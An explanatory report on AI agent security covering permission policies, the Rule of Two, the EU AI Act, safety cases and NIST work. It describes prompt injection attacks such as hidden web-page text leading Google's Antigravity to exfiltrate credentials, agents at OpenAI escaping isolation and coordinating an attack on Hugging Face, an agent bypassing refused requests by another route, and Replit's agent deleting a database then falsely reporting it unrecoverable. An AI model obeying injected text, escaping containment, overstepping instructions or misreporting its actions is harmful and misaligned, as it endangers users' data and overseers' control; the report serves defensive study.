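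People did better than Anthropic's testers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. The short session and plain-language descriptions of each action may explain the better result. Some of the actions participants let through were also reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

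Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent asked. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

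Uninformative approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

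Agents could ask for approval less often and more clearly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to specific effects. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, its designs needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task and completed all 97 tasks, although simulated users gave the approvals. According to the paper, approval protects only against effects the prompt covers.

Another option is to ask the user to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to look at plans more carefully, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan also can't cover everything the agent will discover, so the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

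Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner described refusing several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A rule in the harness that covered every route to the same effect would have removed that doubt.

### Would robust models be enough?

Models may become so hard to fool that most of these outside controls are unnecessary. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average.

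The four-agent study also contains some support for this view, although Pirch and colleagues emphasise the opposite. When they repeated their attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 instead of Qwen3.5, the number that worked fell from 16 to 5. On IronClaw, which already had more protection, it fell only from 7 to 6. To save money, they didn't rewrite the attacks to suit the stronger model. The figure of 5 for OpenClaw may therefore be too low, since a simple rewording had been enough to overcome a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

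Robust models are a reasonable defence for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo, but a poor sole defence for one that can make large payments. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were optimised against an older Claude model and weren't adapted to newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19% of the time in the same test when it had full access to the computer, so a company that switched models could lose most of its protection. Resistance to attackers also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 broke enforceable airline rules in 20% of runs even though the rules were in its instructions.

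*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model makes the defender's job easier, but argues that security must not depend on the model alone. The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This has been true so far, but nobody has proved that it will hold for future models.

### Can outside controls contain a capable model?

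One worry is that models will become capable enough to break out of any sandbox. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents got past their isolation through shared infrastructure, without any outside attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that defenders should treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. An operating system's kernel has to safely handle any system call from a hostile program, and every interface an agent can reach has to meet the same standard. On this view, the incident revealed a gap in the boundary, which should be strengthened.

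That answer is fair in principle, but it assumes that developers can build such a boundary. Boundaries in conventional systems have often failed, and so have those in OpenClaw's harness, even though it is new. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities makes every remaining bug more dangerous. Outside controls therefore still depend partly on the model. A rule treats a request the same way whichever model makes it, but a stronger model may find a way around the rule. The tests on the four agents can't establish how serious this problem is, because the attacks mostly used the agents' ordinary tools and did not try to find new flaws in a sandbox.

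Developers can make escape harder by giving the agent fewer interfaces and keeping the rule-enforcing code small, as Anderson recommended in 1972. They can also give the agent no credentials, although a capable agent might look for some elsewhere. None of these measures helps if the policy permits the harmful action.

### The mechanism travels, the policy doesn't

The same container software can isolate a coding agent or an email agent, and the same interpreter can run CaMeL programs for either. Such mechanisms generalise about as well as conventional security mechanisms, except that a stronger model might break them.

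The policy that a mechanism enforces has to suit the deployment, so no general-purpose product can set it fully in advance. Hong and colleagues could not implement ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. In the example of Bob's address, whether a company can safely trust its staff directory depends partly on who can edit it.

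A company does not have to rewrite its policy for each new model. Hong and colleagues used the same airline rules with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the rules blocked every violation with both models. The company does have to revise the policy when the agent gets new tools, new data or a new task.

Yan tried to make policies more portable by writing them in terms of consequences, such as "spend money" or "delete something", which apply to any tool. A model sorts each tool into these categories based on its description. In a simulation on 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Across repeated runs on ten difficult tools, the model gave five of them inconsistent action labels. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. But people could correct the labels once for each version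 of a tool and share them, because a tool that can delete files can do so in every deployment. Each company would then only have to decide which deletions to allow.

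## Which agent deployments are high-risk?

Few companies can write a tailored policy, monitor closely and provide careful human review for every agent they run, so somebody has to decide in advance which deployments need these safeguards. Several published schemes can help, but they classify even quite ordinary agents differently.

### Why the model alone doesn't settle it

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which hidden instructions could make a model send a user's private data to an attacker. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Those fixes presumably did not make the models less likely to follow hidden instructions.

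A new tool can make an agent riskier. GitHub's connector for agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and publish proposed changes, so an attacker who planted instructions in a bug report could get private code published. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through its browser. In a plain chat window, the same model would not have had access to a workspace.

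Even identically configured agents can carry different risks. If an attacker steals a student's calendar, the harm is mostly embarrassment. If the calendar belongs to a lawyer working on a secret merger, the names of the people she is meeting could be worth millions to a trader.

The model still affects how often attacks succeed. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 skilled injection attempts a year. At the rates Dziemian and colleagues measured in their competition, about 5 would succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 and 85 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each success costs the company $10,000, choosing Opus over Gemini would save $800,000 a year. The choice matters far less if the agent can only read public web pages and answer questions about them.

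The model also affects how often an agent makes mistakes when no attacker is involved, and a stronger model may find a way out of its sandbox.

### Stakes, access and purpose

The non-profit Partnership on AI looks at the consequences of failure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from September 2025, uses three factors to decide how closely automatic monitoring should follow an agent:

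- **Stakes** are how serious a failure would be. Scheduling is a low-stakes task, while altering critical code is a high-stakes one.
- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions has more of them than one that follows a fixed workflow.

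An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into stealing data. The outside channel can be as simple as a link for the user to click. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

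- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule's wording is broader than Willison's, so it covers sabotage as well as theft. It restricts only agents that need all three properties, which must be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta considers the rule necessary only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

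An email assistant has all three properties by default, and its developer can remove any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also have different combinations of these properties at different points in a session. For example, it could browse the web without any private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

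The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet extra requirements.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain how to apply these categories. An agent's purpose is whatever its provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. But a provider that markets an agent as suitable for almost anything can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use can also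 become responsible for the provider's duties.

Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028. One reason is that the technical standards are late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

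### Three agents, different verdicts

Here are three hypothetical deployments. A calendar assistant reads one person's calendar and incoming invitations, moves meetings, and sends invitations. A coding agent repairs a company's live service. It reads only the company's own files, and its production credentials let it change the code and data that customers rely on. A benefits agent reads applications for unemployment benefit, checks them against government records, and recommends approval or refusal to a case handler.

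| Deployment | Partnership on AI's factors | Rule of Two | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar assistant | Low stakes, though nobody can recall a sent invitation | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Not high-risk |
| Coding agent | High stakes, often irreversible | [B] and [C], so it may run alone | Usually not high-risk |
| Benefits agent | High stakes, but reversible until someone acts on the advice | [A] and [B], so it may run alone | High-risk |

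The Rule of Two is strictest with the calendar assistant, which looks like the least dangerous of the three. Any stranger can send it an invitation with instructions in the description, and the assistant can then send out private details in its own invitation. Partnership on AI gives scheduling as an example of low stakes and access to sensitive personal data as an example of high stakes, so the assistant fits both categories.

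The coding agent passes the Rule of Two because it reads nothing that an outsider wrote. It closely resembles one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that works at speed with little human involvement. Meta would protect such an agent by filtering everything it reads by author. This is hard because an error log can contain whatever a customer typed just before the error, and an agent that reads such a log has all three properties.

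The AI Act usually leaves the coding agent out too, for a different reason. Software in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and a member state has formally designated the operator as critical. In the European Commission's cloud computing examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a data centre is high-risk, but one that manages trouble tickets is not. An agent that could erase every customer's data would normally fall outside this category, because it isn't meant to protect anything physical.

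The benefits agent is clearly high-risk under the Act. The Commission's examples include a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. Even a system that only flags applications for a fraud check is high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but a provider can't avoid this classification by splitting the agent into small modules that each do one such task. The Commission treats the modules as a single system if their joint output influences the decision, and it explicitly mentions agents.

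The schemes rate deployments differently because they measure different things. Partnership on AI's factors describe how large the harm could be, while the Rule of Two describes whether an injected instruction has everything it needs to cause that harm. The AI Act's list largely concerns people whose lives depend on a decision and who may have had no say in whether an agent was used.

The schemes also differ on human approval. Under the Rule of Two, approval makes an otherwise forbidden combination acceptable. Under the AI Act, a provider can't make a system low-risk by adding a human to the process, although high-risk systems must have human oversight. The Act's position is easier to defend because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

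### What the Rule of Two catches and misses

The rule would have flagged the Antigravity attack, which needed an untrusted page, access to credentials and a browser that could send them out. It is also easy to apply, because a developer can usually count the properties by reading the list of tools, without running the model. Changing the model doesn't change the count, so the rule carries over between agents more easily than most other safeguards.

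Memory makes the counting harder because the rule applies to one session at a time. After an attack like Rehberger's on ChatGPT's memory, a developer might think a later chat has no untrusted input because the user hasn't opened any web pages in it. To apply the rule correctly, the developer has to treat anything the agent saved during a session with untrusted input as untrusted too.

The rule can also miss an attack when the agent's answer itself causes the harm. Suppose someone who doesn't qualify for benefits hides an instruction in a payslip for any AI system to recommend approval. The benefits agent can't pay or write to anyone, so it has only two properties and passes. But if the case handler trusts its recommendation, the fraud succeeds. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's reply as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule doesn't cover. That is reasonable for a travel assistant,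 but not for an agent whose replies determine who gets paid.

The rule doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker. If the benefits agent mistakes a monthly income for a weekly one in 1% of 50,000 applications, it misjudges 500 people even though nobody has tricked it. A coding agent can follow the rule and still delete the wrong database table. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

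Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's work on safety, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that limits on access assume people can predict how an agent will fail. She concludes that companies also need monitoring for the failures they didn't predict. But Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

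It makes more sense to classify deployments by the harm they could do. A deployment is high-risk if a plausible failure, whatever its cause, could do serious harm before anyone could stop or correct it. By this criterion, the coding agent and the benefits agent are high-risk. The lawyer's calendar assistant may be too, but the student's is not.

All three schemes still help in applying this criterion. Partnership on AI's factors help estimate how bad and how lasting the harm would be. The Rule of Two identifies one common way such harm happens, and the AI Act's list is a reminder to count harm to people other than the user. None gives much weight to scale, although even a small error rate can produce 500 wrong recommendations when an agent handles enough cases. Two careful companies could still classify the same agent differently, because "plausible" and "serious" are matters of judgement.

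### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they had no customers. Rules for products can easily fail to cover such a deployment. The AI Act does not list cybersecurity testing as a high-risk use, and it generally excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market. The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties may cover some internal use, but they apply to the model, not to each deployment.

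The other two schemes might not have rated these agents as high-risk either. Partnership on AI gives actions in a sandbox or test environment as examples of reversible actions. The agents would have seemed fairly safe under the Rule of Two because the design gave them no internet access and no route to anyone's private data. But the agents got past their isolation, so an assessor should also consider what an agent could reach if one barrier failed.

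The Frontier Model Forum compares agents that work inside an organisation to insider threats. These agents may receive fewer hostile messages than a public chatbot, but they often have much wider access. At an AI company, they could have access to training code, safety monitors and the weights of unreleased models. An agent that corrupted a training run could affect every product built on the resulting model, so the harm might reach millions of people who never used the agent.

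AI companies have some advantages as deployers, because they have expert staff and detailed logs and can switch off an internal agent without disappointing customers. These advantages help only if the company uses them in time, and OpenAI didn't run its monitors on the agents' records until after the break-in.

### A safety case for one deployment

Once a company knows a deployment is high-risk, it needs a reason to believe the deployment is safe enough to run. The rail and nuclear industries have long used safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

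For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it will permanently destroy customer data no more than once a century. Suppose that it makes 5,000 changes a year and that one in 1,000 would destroy data. A trial run on a copy of the database catches nine in ten of these, and backups fail one time in 50. The expected number of permanent losses per year is

5,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01,

or one in a hundred years.

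Each of these figures needs its own evidence. If testers see no destructive changes in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. The trials have to resemble the agent's real work, and they have to use the whole configuration because a model's measured safety can change with its harness.

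The multiplication also assumes that the protections fail independently. If the agent's credentials let it delete the backups, a single mistake could destroy both copies. In the worst case, the last factor becomes 1 and the expected loss rises to 0.5 a year. The safety case therefore has to show that the agent can't reach the backups, which an engineer can check by inspecting the agent's permissions.

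An error rate from ordinary trials is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. The company would need a separate argument that covers attacks, perhaps that the agent never reads anything an outsider wrote. The Rule of Two provides a ready-made argument of this kind for the safety case. The safety case should also list the hazards the company considered and the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model or tool.

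Some of this work could be reused in a safety case for the benefits agent, but less than one might hope.

| Claim about the coding agent | Evidence | Can the benefits agent's safety case reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox blocks all unapproved addresses | Code review and direct tests | Yes, with the same set-up and a model no better at breaking out |
| The model rarely obeys hidden instructions | Adaptive attacks in this harness | Only as a first estimate |
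| The agent can't reach the backups | Inspection of its permissions | Only the method, since the permissions differ |
| The agent seldom makes a destructive change | Thousands of trials | No, because a wrong recommendation is a different error |
| Staff can restore lost data within a day | Regular drills | No, because restoring a record doesn't pay a missed month's rent |

The reusable claims are mostly about mechanisms, while claims about tasks, people and consequences have to be made again. The benefits agency would also have to show several things that the coding agent's owner never had to consider, namely that its agent doesn't make more mistakes with some groups of applicants than with others, that case handlers notice bad recommendations, and that appeals are quick enough to prevent hardship.

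Suppliers could save their customers some effort by publishing the reusable claims with the conditions under which they hold. A sandbox vendor could state which versions it tested and against which models, and a model developer could publish attack results for each common type of harness. Deployers would still have to put the argument together, and they often lack the information to do so now.

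## What would a field devoted to preventing high-risk deployments have to cover?

A company that writes a safety case can inspect its own agent's permissions and test its own backups, but it can't easily find out how a model behaves in other companies' harnesses, which attacks are circulating, or how often similar agents have caused harm. Somebody else has to collect and share that evidence.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the US government's NIST, published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked the public what this work should include. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official summary of the replies, appeared in May as NIST AI 800-5. It reports wide agreement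 among commenters that agents bring novel security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The agreement about novel threats is weak evidence, because the request asked which threats were "unique" to agents and set ordinary software flaws aside.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews the more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a separate one.

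### What vulnerability reporting catches

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the vendor and keeps quiet until the vendor has written a patch. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so anyone running the software can check whether their version is affected. Many vendors pay for such reports through bug bounties.

This system already works for harness code. OWASP's 2026 report on agent security tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. Help Net Security lists the five with the most published security advisories: n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). A product can have a high count because many people have looked for flaws and its developers publish what they find, so the counts don't rank the products by safety. One flaw in OWASP's report let the output of OpenAI's Codex tool redefine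 the boundary of the tool's own sandbox. An engineer can find the code responsible for a flaw like that, change it, and test the result.

Frequent releases make review difficult even here. Seven of the projects release updates daily or faster, and one, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours. A reviewer who needs a week to check one version of it would finish 21 releases behind. A reviewer who has checked one version also still knows little about the next. The publisher of a tool called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. In March 2026, backdoored versions of LiteLLM, which connects dozens of agent frameworks to their models, were available for three hours, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times.

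A model's behaviour fits the system much less well.

| Institution | Flaw in harness code | Model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public identifier | Names a product and the affected versions | The weakness appears in many products, at a different rate in each |
| Private disclosure | Ends when the patch is ready | Has no natural end, because there may never be a complete fix |
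| Patch | Changes particular lines, and a test can confirm it | Retraining changes the model as a whole, and the fix may not hold in other settings |
| Bug bounty | Pays for a flaw that others can reproduce | Has to define how often an attack must work |

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the Center for a New American Security, attributes the mismatch with conventional software security to the billions of learned parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code, and the only sign that an agent has been compromised may be subtly wrong output.

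Confirming a fix is especially hard. Suppose an injection works half the time on a model. After the developer retrains the model, a tester tries the injection 20 times and it always fails. By the 3/n rule, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is now below about 15%, and only for that wording in that harness.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network both asked for an AI counterpart to the CVE catalogue or an extension of related databases. A useful entry would have to give the whole configuration, the number of attempts, the success rate, and the other models on which someone had tried the attack. Entries would also need agreed terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) offers a draft NIST vocabulary for this purpose, but it covers attacks, so accidents would need their own categories.

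The people running the catalogue would then have to decide what to publish. Once a vendor has patched an ordinary bug, publishing the details mainly endangers customers who haven't updated, but publishing a working prompt injection that has no complete fix endangers everyone who uses the model. This is why the Gray Swan competition's organisers held back most of the attacks.

### Sampling configurations

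Hayum and colleagues list ten properties that determine how risky a deployment is, including its input channels, memory, sandboxing, logging and human checkpoints. They advise security teams to assess the properties separately and in combination, but they have no measurements of how much each one matters.

Researchers could get such measurements without testing everything. Suppose each of the ten properties is either strong or weak, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible profiles. If the risk depends only on the individual properties and on pairs of them, a formula for it has

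1 + 10 + 45 = 56

unknown numbers: a baseline, one for each property and one for each pair. In principle, 56 well-chosen configurations are enough to estimate them all, though real measurements are noisy and would require more. The researchers could then use the formula to predict the results for 20 configurations they had left out, and test those too. Good predictions would let companies estimate the risk of a configuration nobody had tested. Bad ones would be better evidence than any so far that results from one agent don't generalise to others.

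The existing studies cover only part of this. Gringras varied the model and the harness, and Dziemian and colleagues varied the model and the scenario, but neither varied permissions or human oversight.

A full study needs access to products from competing companies, so a government body is the obvious candidate to run it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But these evaluations focus on capabilities that matter for national security, and developers often supply the models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that a bank or a benefits office has deployed.

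The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that in November it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It still issues guidance but no longer publishes its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform.

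### Tests that keep up with releases

The Frontier Model Forum says many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing. It also wants standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them.

Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, supporting the higher figure takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A product with a new release every eight hours would need to run more than ten trials every second. An operator of critical infrastructure would do better to freeze a version, test it thoroughly, and accept going without the latest features. It would still need some way to apply urgent security fixes without repeating all the tests.

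Most companies will have to make do with less thorough testing. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang of the password company 1Password recommends automatically running a predefined set of attacks after any change to the model, prompt or configuration, with human experts reviewing only the results that changed. This takes little expert time and can reveal when an update has made an agent worse. However, the attacks are fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

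Automated attackers should make adaptive testing cheaper. A Stanford laboratory reports that its tool AutoRedTeamer cut computing costs by 42–58% compared with simpler methods and found a wider range of weaknesses. NIST has taken a different approach, aimed at developers who tune their models to known tests. In July 2026 it launched a testbed that uses test material it keeps secret, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secret questions help make comparisons fair, but they don't adapt to the model's answers.

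### Who writes the rules?

Enforcing rules outside the model has wide support. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all told NIST that an agent needs at least one deterministic layer of enforcement. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants each agent to run in its own virtual machine instead of a container, because containers on one computer share an operating-system kernel.

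The general official frameworks tell companies to set up risk committees and keep documents, but don't explain how to check the arguments an agent passes to a tool or test whether several agents stay contained. Many commenters therefore want NIST to publish "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's Agent Control Standard requires that people be able to inspect an agent, trace what it did and why, and control it.

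Most of the rules still have to be written. Hong and colleagues had to work through each policy by hand to find what code could enforce. A field could maintain tested sets of rules for common jobs, such as paying refunds or managing a calendar, much as OWASP maintains its advice on SQL injection. Each company would still have to adapt the rules, but it wouldn't have to write them from scratch. Hayum and colleagues argue that safe settings should be the default, because most users won't write policies themselves.

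The Frontier Model Forum lists adaptive least privilege, which grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it immediately afterwards, as an open research problem. The Forum acknowledges that this works poorly for recurring jobs. Daily requests to renew access would also encourage people to approve them out of habit.

### Which agent acted, and for whom?

Rules about who may do what are of little use if the system can't identify who is acting. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agents is the common practice of users sharing their own passwords and access keys with them.

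Suppose Alice gives her AI assistant her password and it deletes a customer's record. The deletion is logged under Alice's name. If the assistant had its own identity, Alice could have delegated to it only the right to read customer records until 5pm. The database would then have blocked the deletion and logged it as an attempt by the assistant, acting for Alice.

NIST has a separate project on agent identity. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards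 and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

The login standards companies use today assume that an application behaves predictably and that only one party has to prove its identity. But an agent acting for someone involves at least two parties, and it may pass part of the job to another agent. CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes secure agents that can work with one another's systems, could help, and Hayum and colleagues want CAISI to support open standards for verifying agents' identities.

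Interactions between agents from different companies are the hardest case. Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the channel between two agents but verifies nothing about the agents themselves. A model's developer could sign a statement that its model produced a certain reply, but can't vouch for a harness that someone else built. NIST's identity project has left external agents from untrusted sources for later, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

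Verifying an agent's identity is also not enough to protect against prompt injection. If an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward an invoice to a thief, the mail server still accepts the message because the assistant has proved its identity. Preventing the theft also requires narrow permissions and a deterministic check on where the assistant may send the invoice.

Several companies want NIST to adopt their own identity systems, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST adopts will become the default that every competitor has to build around.

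### Incidents with and without an attacker

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under these practices, companies should design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly recommends treating the model as a possible attacker of its own container.

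The practices also define a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker instructed them. The distinction helps with finding the cause afterwards, since an agent that was tricked needs different fixes from one that disobeyed.

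The definition is less useful in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause. It also isn't always clear what counts as an instruction. One of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after another posted "GO" on their message board. If the agent that posted the message counts as an adversarial source, the actions of the agent that joined were instructed and arguably fall outside the definition, although no human attacker was involved.

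OWASP takes nearly the opposite view, that one team should handle both safety and security for agents acting on live data. Its example is a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. There was no attacker, but one could have exploited the same permissions. OWASP is right about containment, which has to work before investigators can tell whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

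NIST's general guide to incident response is also due for revision. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for security incidents and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans work on logs, because ordinary logs may lack evidence that investigators need.

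How long companies keep those logs also matters. Hayum and colleagues suggest a voluntary minimum retention period, such as 30 days, for data about agents' behaviour but not for the content of users' conversations. Some business customers insist that providers store nothing. In OpenAI's case, agents had begun leaving one another notes ten weeks before the company connected them to the break-in, so a 30-day record would not have included the earliest notes.

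Victims need information as well. Legal reporting deadlines range from four hours for major incidents under the EU's rules for financial firms to 15 days under California's law on frontier models. A deadline can't help much until the company realises its agent was responsible, and OpenAI realised this four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the new practices leave victims exposed. He is an executive at a security vendor, but the practices are indeed written mainly for the organisations that run the agents.

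### Groups of agents

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, warned NIST that agents sharing one model could all fail together, which would make the total risk far larger than an estimate based on testing a single agent. Suppose 10,000 companies run agents that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one each year. If they all come from one shared flaw, there are none in most years and 10,000 at once in about one year in a hundred. Both cases average 100 failures a year, but no incident team could handle 10,000 in the same week.

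Attacks can also spread from agent to agent. Hayum and colleagues cite the Agent Smith experiment, in which a single agent started with a jailbreak in its memory. After 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one conversations, the jailbreak had reached all of the million agents in the network. This is not far from the fastest possible spread. If each compromised agent can pass the jailbreak to one other per round, the number of compromised agents can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). Hayum and colleagues point out that real networks are less uniform, and a mixture of models and harnesses would probably slow the spread.

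In another study they cite, agents shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Only two of the 15 models managed it sustainably, and nobody could have learned this by testing the agents one at a time. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved.

NIST has a task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, where companies that build and test highly capable agents discuss incidents. Researchers still need realistic tests with many agents from different developers. They also need agents that can authenticate one another, and the Future of Life Institute says agents can almost never do this.

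### Deciding not to deploy

In its request, NIST asked how security problems hold back the adoption of agents, but not when a company should decide against using one. Under the October practices, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only when its leadership is satisfied. But the leaders who make this decision often want the product to launch.

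Outsiders may gain some financial influence over deployments. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a voluntary NIST standard to appear in government contracts, negligence cases and insurers' requirements, which would make it hard for companies to ignore. An insurer that refuses to cover an agent with access to its own backups would in effect be making a deployment decision. To set a sensible premium, though, the insurer would need to know how often such agents fail.

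Standards can also be set too early. A trade group quoted by Cybersecurity Dive warned that premature mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which are best. That is a fair objection to requiring a particular architecture, but a poor one to requiring companies to report incidents, because people would use those reports to find out which methods are best.

### No comparison of results

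Nobody yet knows which security frameworks reduce harm from agents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that no large, long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations using technically specific frameworks and those relying on broader governance. He considers the field too young for such a controlled comparison. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which sells AI security, so he had some reason to claim that better evidence exists.

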